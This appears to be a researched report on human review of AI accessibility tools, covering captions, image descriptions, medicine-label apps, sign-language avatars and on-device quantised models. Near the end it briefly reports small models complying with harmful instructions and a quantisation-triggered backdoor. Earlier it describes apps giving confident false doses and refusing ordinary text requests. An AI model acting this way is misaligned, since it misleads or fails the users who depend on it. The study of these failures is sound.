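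Suppose a hospital makes a video about a new antibiotic. If it machine-translates the script into Spanish, a qualified translator has to review the translation. If it uses speech recognition to caption the English version for deaf patients, the regulation requires the captions to communicate as effectively as the soundtrack. Captions that give the wrong dose would not meet that standard, but the hospital might learn of the mistake only when a patient complained.

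### Captions and image descriptions

Most accessibility laws rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. WCAG has three levels (A, AA and AAA). Laws usually require AA, which includes everything in A.

At level A, recorded video with sound needs captions for speech and for any other sounds viewers need to understand it, such as an alarm. An image needs a text alternative (alt text) that serves the same purpose, unless the image is purely decorative. For recorded video, level AA also requires audio description, a spoken account of what happens on screen.

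The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) don't require a person to write or check captions or descriptions, and they set no accuracy percentage. A model's description of an image meets the requirement if it serves the same purpose as the image. Software can easily detect a missing description but can't reliably judge whether a description serves that purpose. For example, a hospital's diagram might show patients that they should shake an inhaler before using it. The description "A woman holding an inhaler" is true and would pass an automated check, but it leaves out the instruction.

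The W3C comes closer to requiring review for captions. According to its guidance, automatic captions don't meet users' needs or accessibility requirements unless someone has confirmed that they are fully accurate. In its example, a cook says to broil something for "4 to 5 minutes" and not to preheat the oven, but the automatic captions give 45 minutes and tell viewers to preheat it. The guidance is not part of WCAG, but an organisation probably couldn't confirm full accuracy without having someone listen to the recording.

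The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires television captions to be accurate, synchronised with the sound, complete from beginning to end, and placed so that they don't cover important parts of the picture. Accurate captions match the spoken words in their original order. The FCC set no minimum accuracy percentage, and broadcasters may choose their own captioning method as long as the captions meet these standards. The rules also apply to television programmes shown online, but not to a video that a hospital makes for its own website.

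A public hospital's website comes under a different rule, issued by the US Justice Department in 2024, which requires state and local public bodies to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. As published, the rule gave bodies serving 50,000 people or more until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones until 26 April 2027. These dates are worth checking for later changes, because HHS has extended a deadline in its parallel rule for the organisations it funds. It announced that extension on 7 May 2026, days before larger organisations had to comply.

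The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers products and services such as computers, online shops, consumer banking and e-books, and exempts very small service companies. Businesses may keep using some older equipment to provide services until 28 June 2030. For services that give access to television programmes, the Act requires subtitles to arrive with adequate quality and in sync with the sound and picture, but it doesn't require anyone to review them.

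| Rule | Material | Human reviewer or result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) | Machine translation in US health programmes | Qualified human translator, if one of three conditions applies |
| 45 CFR 92.202 | Communication with disabled people in the same programmes | Result: as effective as communication with others |
| WCAG | Captions, image descriptions and other web content | Result |
| W3C guidance | Automatic captions | Someone has to confirm full accuracy |
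| FCC rules | Television captions | Result: accurate, synchronised, complete and well placed |
| Justice Department rule | Websites and apps of US public bodies | Result: WCAG 2.1 level AA |
| European Accessibility Act | Listed products and services | Result |

A rule that specifies only the required result helps disabled people because an organisation can't defend bad captions by showing that someone signed them off. But such a rule usually takes effect after the harm has occurred. A rule requiring a reviewer applies earlier, but it helps only if the reviewer catches the errors.

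### How to measure the quality of captions

If a rule requires accurate captions, an organisation may want a number to show that it complies. The oldest measure is the word error rate, which compares the captions with a correct transcript:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*W*

Here *S* is the number of words the captions replace with wrong ones, *D* the number they leave out, *I* the number they add, and *W* the number of words in the correct transcript. A lower rate is better. The measure treats all words alike, so leaving out an "um" counts as much as leaving out a drug's name.

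Romero-Fresco and Martínez designed the NER model partly to fix this. They developed it for live subtitles, but an organisation can apply the same arithmetic to a recording:

NER score = (*N* − *E* − *R*)/*N* × 100

*N* is the number of words in the captions. *E* covers editing errors, such as leaving out part of what the speaker said, and *R* covers recognition errors, in which a person mishears the speech or software transcribes it incorrectly. An assessor gives each error a weight of 0.25 if it is minor, 0.5 if it is standard and 1 if it is serious. A serious error changes the meaning in a way viewers could easily believe. Captions need a score of at least 98% to be acceptable.

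Suppose the hospital's antibiotic video has a caption file of 500 words. The pharmacist says "do not take with food", and the captions read "do take with food". An assessor would count this as a serious recognition error, so *R* is 1 and *E* is 0:

(500 − 0 − 1)/500 × 100 = 99.8%

The file passes easily, even though it tells deaf patients to do the opposite of what the pharmacist advised. Its word error rate of about 0.2% also looks excellent. The file could contain ten reversed instructions and still pass with 98%, while a file with 41 minor errors, such as harmless misspellings, would fail with 97.95%.

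Weighting errors by severity doesn't solve the problem, because a serious error can count only four times as much as a minor one and the score is averaged over the whole file. The other 499 words don't help a patient who follows the one wrong sentence. Averages make more sense for a long news broadcast, where a viewer who misses a word can usually work out the meaning from context.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people have helped to build better measures. Kafle and Huenerfauth developed one based on how important each word is to the meaning and how far an error would mislead a reader. It matched the judgements of deaf and hard-of-hearing participants better than the word error rate did. Like the word error rate, though, it scores a whole text, so it could obscure a single dangerous mistake in a long file.

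A reviewer has to look for small errors that have large effects. In a medical video, these are mostly missing negatives, wrong numbers and units, confused drug names, and omitted warnings. She should also check that the captions identify the right speaker. If a patient says "I stopped taking it after two days" and the captions attribute the line to the doctor, viewers could mistake a bad example for medical advice.

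A reviewer has to listen to the audio when checking captions, because an error such as "do take with food" for "don't take with food" still reads as a normal sentence. She also has to look at the image when checking a description. A sensible release rule would set a minimum score for the whole file and reject any file with an error that could injure someone, whatever its score.

### What happens when people edit AI drafts

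Starting from a machine's draft can make the final text worse. In *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring* (Mack, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021), people describing images in PowerPoint wrote significantly worse descriptions when they started from an automatic one than when they started from an empty box. Image models were much weaker in 2021, so the effect may be smaller now. But the result fits the evidence on automation bias, and it suggests having writers note what an image is for before they see the draft.

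The researchers also interviewed screen-reader users, who disagreed considerably with them about what makes a good description. For a chart of hospital waiting times, a sighted reviewer might approve "a bar chart with four blue bars" because it is correct, but a blind reader wants to know which hospital has the shortest wait.

Reviewers of plain-language text can also be too easily satisfied. In *Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave 150 online participants summaries of medical research. They rated the AI's summaries about as highly as human-written ones, but understood the human-written ones significantly better. Ten automatic quality measures also failed to reflect people's judgements. An editor who asked only whether a summary read well would probably have approved the AI's version. A better test is to ask a few readers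 what they would do after reading the summary.

AI-simplified text can still be easier to understand than the original. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either dense original texts or versions that a language model had simplified. Those who read the simplified versions answered questions correctly 3.9 percentage points more often, and the gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles. This is compatible with Guo's result, because Guo compared AI text with summaries that people had already written for lay readers.

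Neither experiment compared AI drafts before and after a person edited them, so neither shows how much a reviewer adds. Both tested general readers, and people with intellectual disabilities may respond differently. Inclusion Europe, an organisation of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, tells organisations to involve people with intellectual disabilities whenever they produce easy-to-read information.

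Disabled reviewers can catch problems that others miss, but often can't do the whole check. A blind reviewer can tell that a description is confusing or leaves out what she needs, but not that it describes the wrong picture. A deaf reviewer can tell that captions disappear too quickly, but may be unable to tell that a "not" is missing. Someone with an intellectual disability can show that a leaflet is hard to follow, but a pharmacist has to confirm that a simplified version still gives the right dose.

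An organisation needs two reviewers for important material. One compares the draft with its source, and the other uses the draft as its intended reader would.

### Whether required review leaves people with less

Review costs money, and an organisation that can't afford it may publish less. In 2016, the Justice Department found that much of the free online video from the University of California, Berkeley was inaccessible, partly because captions were missing or inaccurate. In 2017, the university withdrew more than 20,000 lecture recordings from public view instead of captioning them.

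Reviewing machine translations before release limits how many can be published. Suppose a clinic can pay for 100 hours of a translator's time, and the translator needs two hours to translate a leaflet from scratch or 40 minutes to review a machine's draft. The clinic can publish 50 leaflets translated from scratch or 150 reviewed machine drafts. Without review, it could publish every leaflet it has in every language its patients speak. Someone who reads only Armenian might reasonably prefer an imperfect leaflet to none.

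An inaccurate leaflet can be worse than none. A patient with nothing to read in Armenian is likely to ask for an interpreter, while a patient with a fluent leaflet may follow its mistake at home. She also faces a risk that English-speaking patients don't, because the hospital has checked the English version. If the clinic counted unreviewed leaflets as accessible material, its record would overstate the quality of its service.

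Language errors can also be expensive. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved serious language barriers and cost more than $5 million in total. They also cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions and saved an estimated $161,404 a month per hospital after interpreters' fees. These figures show that the cost of review should be weighed against the cost of errors, but they concern interpreting, so they don't show that reviewing translations saves more than it costs.

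The reply is convincing for medicines, consent forms and appeal deadlines. It is much weaker for an archive of old lectures, where a caption error will rarely hurt anyone and a deaf student is probably better off with rough captions than a deleted video. The American translation rule makes roughly this distinction by limiting review to texts that meet one of its conditions. Berkeley agreed in 2022 to make most of its existing online content accessible, so withdrawal was not the only option.

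An organisation with a large archive could publish low-risk material with captions clearly labelled as unreviewed and give viewers an easy way to report mistakes. Reviewers could then start with the most-watched recordings. The label wouldn't make the captions compliant under the W3C's guidance, so a public body would still have to finish reviewing them by its deadline.

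## Live assistance that only the user can check

A hospital can hold back a captioned video until someone has checked it, but if a third person had to approve each output of a live assistance system, it would usually arrive too late to be useful. A blind person hears a description of a street while she is standing in it, and a deaf person reads a caller's words while the caller is still talking. Other live systems predict sentences for people who cannot speak, translate between signed and spoken languages, or share the steering of a wheelchair with its user.

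The user is the only reviewer of this live assistance, but the disability that makes her need the system often prevents her from checking its output directly. She then has to rely on another sense, another device, her memory or another person.

### A misread medicine label

Suppose a doctor has told a blind woman to take 200 milligrams of a drug, which is one tablet. She photographs the bottle with a phone app, which correctly identifies the contents as prescription tablets. She then asks what strength they are. The model misreads the label and gives the strength as 100 milligrams, so she takes two tablets, double her dose.

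Nothing in the answer would warn a user that it was wrong. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, found such errors in everyday use, including confusion between 100 and 200 milligrams. The curve of a pill bottle makes them more likely. The researchers cite an earlier test in which two reading aids identified every word on flat print such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Newer models read better, but a curved label still hides part of the text from the camera.

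She could check the answer in several ways:

| Check | What it needs | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| A second photograph | Time, and a different angle or better light | Yes, if glare or a cut-off digit caused it, but the model may repeat the mistake |
| A second app | An app that uses a different model | Only if the second model reads the number correctly |
| Touch | A braille or other tactile label giving the strength | Yes with such a label. Without one, she may recognise the bottle but not the strength |
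| Memory | Having taken these tablets before, or remembering what the pharmacist said | Yes, if she remembers taking one. No, if the prescription is new or the strength has changed |
| A call to a sighted person | A connection, someone available, and willingness to show them the label | Very probably, if they read the strength for themselves |

A second app may be less independent than it seems. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, two of the best-known apps, Seeing AI and Be My AI, use similar models from the same family, so they may make the same mistake. Even when the apps disagree, the user doesn't know which is right.

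A sighted helper is a better check, especially if the user asks for the strength before mentioning the app's answer. A pharmacist could look up the strength in the dispensing record without needing a good photograph of the bottle, but the pharmacy may be closed. The user also has to decide to check in the first place, and she has little reason to if the app gives a plausible dose.

App makers know about this risk. OpenAI's 2023 safety report on its first GPT-4 model for images says that Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, warned users not to rely on the feature for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told their participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the AI's information, but participants still asked about medicines, doses and allergens. They may have checked the answers elsewhere, but a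 warning doesn't provide another way to read the label for someone who needs her tablets tonight.

### How blind people check descriptions

An early study suggested that people often explain away a wrong description instead of doubting it. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 posts with automatic image captions. They had warned participants to expect errors, and four of the captions were completely wrong.

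In one post, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant made sense of the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said that she always asked her daughter about a photograph before sharing it, but she admitted that she would probably have shared this one. People's accounts of how they check may therefore not match what they do, though six participants are too few to show how common this is.

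In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who used visual assistance apps daily or weekly, and found more skilful checking. One participant recognised a lavender shirt by its fabric after an app called it light blue. When an app said a package might be an ice pop, another felt it and recognised corn on the cob. A third asked Be My AI for the extension number of his work phone, rang it to check, and reached the school counsellor instead.

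Participants learned an app's limits by trying it on things they already knew. They also avoided tasks they couldn't verify, such as looking for stains on clothes. But in interviews they could only report errors that someone had noticed. Most were also describing older software, whose mistakes were often obvious, such as "dot corn" for "dot com". Only seven of the 26 were using Be My AI, which writes fluent sentences where one wrong digit is much harder to catch.

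Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing the AI's answers with the photographs. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o that described each photograph and then answered questions about it. About 92% of the initial descriptions contained nothing false. Of the 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photographs, the app answered 57% fully correctly and gave false information in response to 22%.

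The app was weakest at reading text. Participants asked 156 questions about text. The app gave false information in 54 cases, gave fully or partly correct answers in 64, and refused to answer in 28. Nearly half of the answers it gave therefore contained false information.

Participants nevertheless gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. Low ratings typically came when someone could check the answer at once. For example, the app told a man that his cheese had no blue mould, but a friend nearby could see some. Users can only lower their ratings for errors they discover. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as answers kept proving correct, much as doctors may stop reading drafts carefully.

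GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones probably misread fewer labels, which would make the remaining errors harder to expect. All the participants were experienced with such apps, so beginners might catch even fewer errors.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a faster way to check a description than asking a second app. They gave 15 blind people descriptions of nine difficult images, one of which showed a medicine. Each participant got a single description for some images, and for others got either nine descriptions, three from each of three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

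Participants flagged an average of 0.5 claims with one description, 2.2 with the list of nine and 2.6 with the summary. Among flagged claims that the researchers could judge, the share of false alarms fell from 22% with one description to 13% with the summary, so participants didn't simply become suspicious of everything.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims to find than one. Participants with the summary also based 94% of their flags on inconsistency between the models. If all three models misread 200 milligrams as 100, the summary would list the wrong dose as a point of agreement and could make the user more confident in it.

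### Captioned telephone calls without an assistant

Live captions raise the same problem for deaf people, and a US regulator has had to decide whether a human must help produce them. A federal fund pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. In the original arrangement, described in Hearing Review (2018), a communications assistant joins the call and repeats the hearing person's words into a speech recognition program, which turns them into captions. The assistant helps produce the captions, but nobody reviews them before the user reads them.

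In June 2018 the FCC allowed companies to caption calls by speech recognition alone. Cost was one reason to consider it. In a proposal published the next month, *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018), the FCC sought to control the programme's "exponential growth". Automatic captions also mean no stranger listens to the call.

Companies first needed certification from the FCC. In 2021, the FCC allowed ClearCaptions to be paid for fully automatic calls on condition that it could verify the quality of the company's actual service to registered users (FCC, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*, 2021). The regulator therefore relied on evidence about the service as a whole instead of human assistance on each call. Almost two years later, it granted ClearCaptions full certification for five years, covering both kinds of captioning (FCC, 2023).

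The FCC was still working out how to measure caption quality when it announced that automatic captions were allowed. The research organisation MITRE had compared automatic captions with human-assisted ones for the regulator, but according to Benton Institute's *FCC Acts to Reform Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service*, the FCC used the same announcement to ask for comments on performance goals and metrics.

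Groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people, including the Hearing Loss Association of America, wanted measurable standards before the FCC relied on automatic services. Taylor (2018) warned in *FCC Looks to Fully Automate Phone Captioning*, published on a hearing-care website, that automation could hasten a decline in quality. The request for standards was reasonable because any comparison of software with human assistants depends on which calls it includes. Software might match an assistant on clear speech but do much worse with a strong accent or a noisy kitchen. A fair test would also measure delay, since an accurate caption is of little use once the caller has moved on.

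CaptionCall introduced automatic captions for busy periods when no assistant was available (FCC, 2021), while Hamilton Relay let users request them as their main method (FCC, 2022). Hamilton's approach gives users more control, because those who value privacy can choose software and those who struggle with its errors can keep an assistant.

The FCC later proposed separate payment rates because automatic captions cost less to provide, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes New Rules for Captioned Phone Calls*. The rates also affect users' choice, since under a single rate a company would earn more from each automatic call and have a reason to steer users towards software.

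Unlike the woman with the tablets, a caption user is on the line with the person who knows the right answer. If a pharmacist says "fifty" and the caption shows "fifteen", the user can ask, "One-five?" This works for doses, times and addresses, but repeating every sentence back would ruin the conversation.

### Sign-language interpreting by AI

Sign-language translation can make errors that neither person is able to notice. Suppose a deaf patient signs that she is not allergic to penicillin, shaking her head to mark the negative, as signers of many sign languages do. If the system recognises her hand signs but misses the headshake, the doctor may hear that she is allergic. The doctor can't read her signing, and she can't hear the translation. Mistakes in translating the doctor's speech are just as hard to catch, because the patient can judge whether an avatar (an animated signing figure) is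 clear, but not whether it matches what the doctor said.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars*, Oncins (2026) notes that signing depends on facial expressions, gaze and body movement, and says interpreting is still "a major challenge" for AI. Captioning software has an easier task because it only has to turn speech into text in the same language.

Deaf organisations have objected for years to how others decide where to use this technology. In a joint statement, the World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) criticised how public authorities were making decisions about signing avatars (WFD and WASLI, 2018). In its *WFD Position Paper on Accessibility* (2019), the WFD asserted deaf people's right to professional interpreting.

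Recent statements deal more directly with AI. The British Deaf Association (2025) complains that others have decided signers would benefit from AI, with little effective engagement with them. According to the abstract of the European Union of the Deaf's *Sign language in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, companies increasingly present avatars as a cheaper alternative to accredited interpreters, which threatens the already fragile status of sign languages. The European Forum of Sign Language Interpreters (efsli, 2025) also objects that developers often seek too little input from the people affected.

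Interpreters have an interest in protecting their jobs, but the deaf federations make much the same complaint for reasons that don't depend on interpreters' income. A hospital that replaces an interpreter with an avatar saves money, while the deaf patient bears the risk of a mistranslation that nobody in the room can detect. By contrast, a deaf signer and an interpreter can check a recorded platform announcement together before the station uses it.

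### Predicted speech and shared steering

Predicted speech is the easiest of these outputs for the user to check. A person who can't speak might type by looking at letters on a screen, one at a time. If she enters "i n w", a language model might offer "I need water" and "I'm not well". She can read both before the device speaks, and only she knows which she meant, so nobody else could review the choice.

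In a 2024 study by Cai and colleagues at Google, two eye-typing users with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, wrote 29% to 60% faster with a system that expanded abbreviations. A study of two people can't show how well the system works for others, but a gain of that size could let someone who types a few words a minute reply before the subject changes.

That same pressure can lead her to accept a sentence that isn't quite what she means. If a doctor asks whether she wants to go on a ventilator and the screen offers "Yes, go ahead" first, choosing it takes much less effort than spelling out her doubts. Listeners can't tell how much of the sentence was hers. For a decision like this, the doctor should ask again without prediction, such as by having her look up for yes and down for no.

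With shared-control wheelchairs, the user can often see the mistake but may be unable to correct it in time. In one simple design, the chair blends two commands:

speed = *a* × (speed the user asks for) + (1 − *a*) × (speed the computer chooses)

Here *a* is the user's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.25, she pushes the joystick for 1 metre per second, and the computer commands a stop because it has detected an obstacle. The chair moves at 0.25 metres per second. Slowing down is useful if the obstacle is a person but infuriating if it is the desk she is trying to reach. Raising *a* to 1 lets her reach the desk but removes the computer's protection.

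The opposite error is more dangerous. If the sensors miss a kerb half a metre ahead and the chair is moving at 1 metre per second, she has half a second to see the drop and pull back. Someone with a tremor or slow movements probably can't react that quickly. An override still helps with the desk, but it can't be the main safeguard against the kerb, so the maker has to show by testing that the chair detects drops reliably.

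### Protection and independence

Some people conclude that users who can't check an output need stronger protection than everyone else. A blind person who doubts an app can't look at the medicine bottle as a sighted person could, and the diary study suggests that she may trust answers that are often wrong. If a hospital has a doctor check medication instructions for patients who could read them anyway, it seems odd to give less protection to someone who can't read the label.

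The argument against compulsory human review is that it denies blind people privacy that sighted people have. A sighted woman can read a pregnancy test alone. If the law required a person to confirm the result for a blind woman, she would have to wait until a stranger was free and show them the test. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly argue that when apps refuse to read sensitive material, they can block information that a blind person would struggle to get privately in any other way.

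Both arguments appeal to equality, but they differ partly on the factual question of what the user would do without the AI. A model that misreads doses makes her less safe if she would otherwise call a pharmacist, but it may make her safer, despite its errors, if she would otherwise guess which bottle is which.

It also matters who chooses the AI. The blind woman chose her app and can stop using it, so compulsory review would override her decision. But when a hospital replaces a deaf patient's interpreter with an avatar, the hospital makes the choice. A right to a human interpreter would give the patient more independence, since she could still choose the avatar. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people to choose* similarly asserts deaf people's right to choose their interpreting services, though it concerns International Sign rather than AI.

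The case for requiring human review is strongest when an organisation imposes a system on someone who can't check its output. When users choose a tool for themselves, the law can protect them better by setting requirements for the maker. For example, a rule could require an app to read doses accurately before its maker advertises it for use with medicines. Such a rule doesn't reduce the user's privacy or slow her down.

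### Help on request, stated doubt, refusal and testing

Human help on request lets users decide whether to involve another person. Of the 26 people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed, 22 used Be My Eyes, whose volunteers help over live video, and 16 used Aira, a paid service with trained agents. A volunteer can tell a user to turn a bottle to the left, a kind of guidance the apps gave poorly at the time. But volunteers and agents can see private details such as a name, an address or a diagnosis, and the service helps only if the user suspects an error. An app could reduce this reliance on suspicion by offering a call whenever someone asks about a dose, regardless of the model's confidence. This would select cases for review by hazard, while the user would still decide whether the review happens.

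An app could instead tell her how likely its answer is to be right. In an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, MacLeod and colleagues varied the wording of captions. Some stressed the chance of being right ("I'm really confident that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a small chance I could be wrong"). People trusted captions that didn't fit the post slightly less when the wording stressed the chance of error (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale).

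A bigger problem is that the model's confidence can be wrong. One caption in the experiment gave a 98% chance that a photograph of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse. In the diary study, the app gave confident-sounding answers even when the text was unreadable.

Blind people disagree about whether they want confidence ratings. Some of Alharbi's participants thought a low score would save time because they would know to find a sighted reader, while another said that either the app worked or it didn't. A user also can't tell from a percentage what to do next. A response like "I can't see the last digit, turn the bottle to the left" would be more useful. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend that apps indicate when their answers are uncertain, but one of their sample responses suggests checking a cake's nutritional label for allergens, which a blind user needs help to read.

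Refusing hazardous tasks would certainly prevent some wrong doses, but it would also withhold correct ones. If the app in the diary study had refused every question about text, it would have prevented 54 answers with false information and lost 64 that were fully or partly right. For medicines, that loss may be acceptable when a human is available, but at night a refusal could leave her with no answer.

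The app's refusals were poorly targeted and mostly happened because it classed material as sensitive. It read out one participant's letter, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar details for another. Under a better rule, the app would refuse to state a dose when the number is blurred or cut off, explain why, and offer another photograph or a call.

Testing with disabled users before release does the most to protect people without taking away their choice, but developers have often left them out. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review in which 82% of studies of smart visual aids did not involve blind people. For a label reader, blind testers should photograph real bottles in their own kitchens, because sighted testers would aim the camera better. A sighted person would need to record the correct strength from each label, since the testers can't check the answers themselves.

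If the app reads 300 bottles without getting a dose wrong, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean three or four misread doses a year for someone who checks a label every day. The maker should also plant some wrong answers during supervised sessions, with nobody taking any tablets, to see how many the testers catch and which checks they use. Both new and experienced users should take part, and the maker should repeat the reading test whenever it changes the model.

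## What changes when the model is small or runs on the device

A blind woman may be the only person who hears what her phone reads from a medicine label, whether the model runs on the phone or on a company's server. With a server, the company can keep a record of the answer and replace a faulty model for everyone in an afternoon, but it may never learn of a mistake made by a model on the phone. A model on the phone must also be small, with few enough parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to fit in the phone's memory.

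A model's size affects how often its answers are wrong, while where it runs affects whether anyone besides the user finds out. Either change can occur without the other. A hospital that runs a small model on its own server and logs every output would mainly need to test the model more carefully. A clinic that runs a large model on a workstation with no internet connection would need another way to monitor its outputs.

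### How quantisation works

Developers often shrink a model by quantisation, which stores its parameters at lower precision. Three billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which many phones can hold.

The saving comes from rounding. A 4-bit number can have only 16 different values, and an 8-bit number 256. With *b* bits and evenly spaced values, the gap between neighbouring values is:

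gap = (largest value − smallest value)/(2^*b* − 1)

If a group of parameters lies between −1 and 1, storing each one in 4 bits leaves the available values about 0.13 apart, so a parameter of 0.30 rounds to 0.33. With 8 bits, the values are only about 0.008 apart. Each rounding change is small, but an output depends on a huge number of them, and together they can reverse a close decision.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) gives an example from an image classifier. The original model labelled a photograph a golden retriever, with a probability of 14% against 12% for a cocker spaniel. After conversion to 8 bits, it labelled the same photograph a cocker spaniel, by 16% to 12%.

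Some methods also round the intermediate results that the model calculates for each input. The program that converts the model for a phone or other hardware estimates the range of these results from sample inputs. Two companies could therefore follow the same instructions, use different samples and end up with different models. When Rane converted one model twice, using a different set of 256 images each time, the two versions disagreed on 3.4% of test images.

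### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

A compressed model may be wrong about different things than the original, even if the two are equally accurate on average. Checking that their accuracy matches therefore doesn't show that a developer's earlier test results still apply.

The flip rate is the share of test items that change between right and wrong. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions about medicines to both versions:

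| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 860 | 40 |
| Original model wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both versions answer 900 questions correctly, so accuracy is unchanged at 90%. But 40 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right:

flip rate = (40 + 40)/1,000 = 8%

This matters for human review because the original model never made 40 of the compressed model's 100 errors. A hospital might have taught its reviewers to look for the original's usual mistakes, or stopped reviewing a type of question that the original always got right, and neither decision would be safe for the compressed model. The new errors could also be worse than the ones they replaced, for example if the original got 40 pharmacy opening hours wrong and the compressed model gets 40 doses wrong instead.

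Flips of this size occur in language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared compressed models with their originals and found that accuracy differed by 2% or less in most cases, but 5% or more of the answers could change. Compressed models with many flips also did significantly worse in a test of longer conversations, so the effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions.

Rane tested five models: four image classifiers and one that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Converting the models without loss of precision changed no decisions. Four of the 8-bit image versions kept nearly the same accuracy as the original but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of its decisions.

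Rane counts any change of answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. In the version with the most changes, about 320 of 7,854 decisions changed. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so the other 104 or so were wrong both before and after. If only changes between right and wrong answers are counted, the flip rate is about 2.8% instead of 4.1%. Published flip rates are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition.

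The two networks designed for mobile devices did much worse. Every 8-bit version of them lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary accuracy test would detect this loss only if the developer ran it on the 8-bit version.

Rane also proposes a check that needs only 200 inputs. Before converting the model, the developer picks the 200 inputs on which it came closest to giving a different answer, then investigates if the converted model changes any of those answers. The check caught all 46 converted versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test, and it raised no false alarms on exact conversions. When the 200 inputs were chosen at random, the check caught 95% of such versions for image models and about two thirds for text models.

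A clean result on these models does not prove that a medical assistant is safe, because they only choose from a list of labels. A medical assistant writes free text, which has no single top answer to compare. A developer could still collect borderline cases, such as questions where small changes in wording alter the advice, and have a clinician read every answer that changes after compression.

### The same file on different hardware

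A compressed model tested on one phone may give different outputs on customers' devices. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran a single 8-bit image model on seven classes of hardware. Two devices agreed on all 1,000 test images if they performed the integer arithmetic in the same way. Otherwise they agreed on only 958 to 965, although accuracy was preserved. The uncompressed version gave the same predictions everywhere.

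Quantisation can also make results more consistent. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), a fully 8-bit model gave exactly the same numbers through two software routes on one processor core, while the uncompressed model's numbers differed slightly. This is compatible with Shin's result, because rounding can erase tiny differences on one chip even if different chips round differently. Developers therefore have to measure consistency on the hardware that customers will use.

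Hardware can also cause more obvious failures. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On a tablet's graphics chip, the model's output became a stream of asterisks once the text it was handling exceeded about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model handled the same text properly on the tablet's main processor, which calculates at higher precision. The app now limits the text to 4,096 tokens. A nurse would notice this failure, but she probably couldn't notice that another clinic's tablet gives a different dose.

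### Size matters separately from compression

Ren's experiments also help separate the effect of having fewer parameters from the effect of compressing them. In one comparison, the assistant's model answered 312 clinical cases from Kenya at three levels of precision. An AI judge rated 16.4% of the answers as harmful at 4 bits and 15.4% at 16 bits, a difference of about three answers.

Model size made a much bigger difference than precision. The share of harmful answers was 26% for a model with 2 billion parameters, 16% for the 4-billion-parameter model in the app, and 6% to 9% for models with 26 to 33 billion. Ren concludes that precision barely matters at this size. That is reasonable for average quality, but the experiment didn't count how many answers switched between harmful and harmless, so the 4-bit and 16-bit versions could still have given harmful answers to different patients.

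Small models can also fail to refuse harmful requests. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, tested seven quantised models on phones with two sets of harmful instructions. Three of the models (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) answered more than 80% of the instructions with no special prompting to get round their safeguards.

This result alone doesn't show that quantisation weakened the models, because the uncompressed versions might have answered just as many. Nakka and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once someone quantises it. An app maker who downloads a model and tests only the full-precision version would miss such an attack.

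A second small model could act as a filter, but Hewitt, Al Tamimi and colleagues, in *A Health-Focused Risk Taxonomy for AI*, found that most of those they tested adapted poorly to health care. They wrote 27 unsafe prompts and asked six safety models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to classify each as safe or unsafe under a stated list of risks. Four of the six caught nearly all the prompts based on two general-purpose lists. On a new list for health care, drawn up with clinicians and other specialists, the results were:

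| Safety model | Health-care prompts caught, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion parameters | 6 |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 2 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 2 |
| Llama Guard, 8 billion | 1 |
| Llama Guard, 1 billion | 1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0 |

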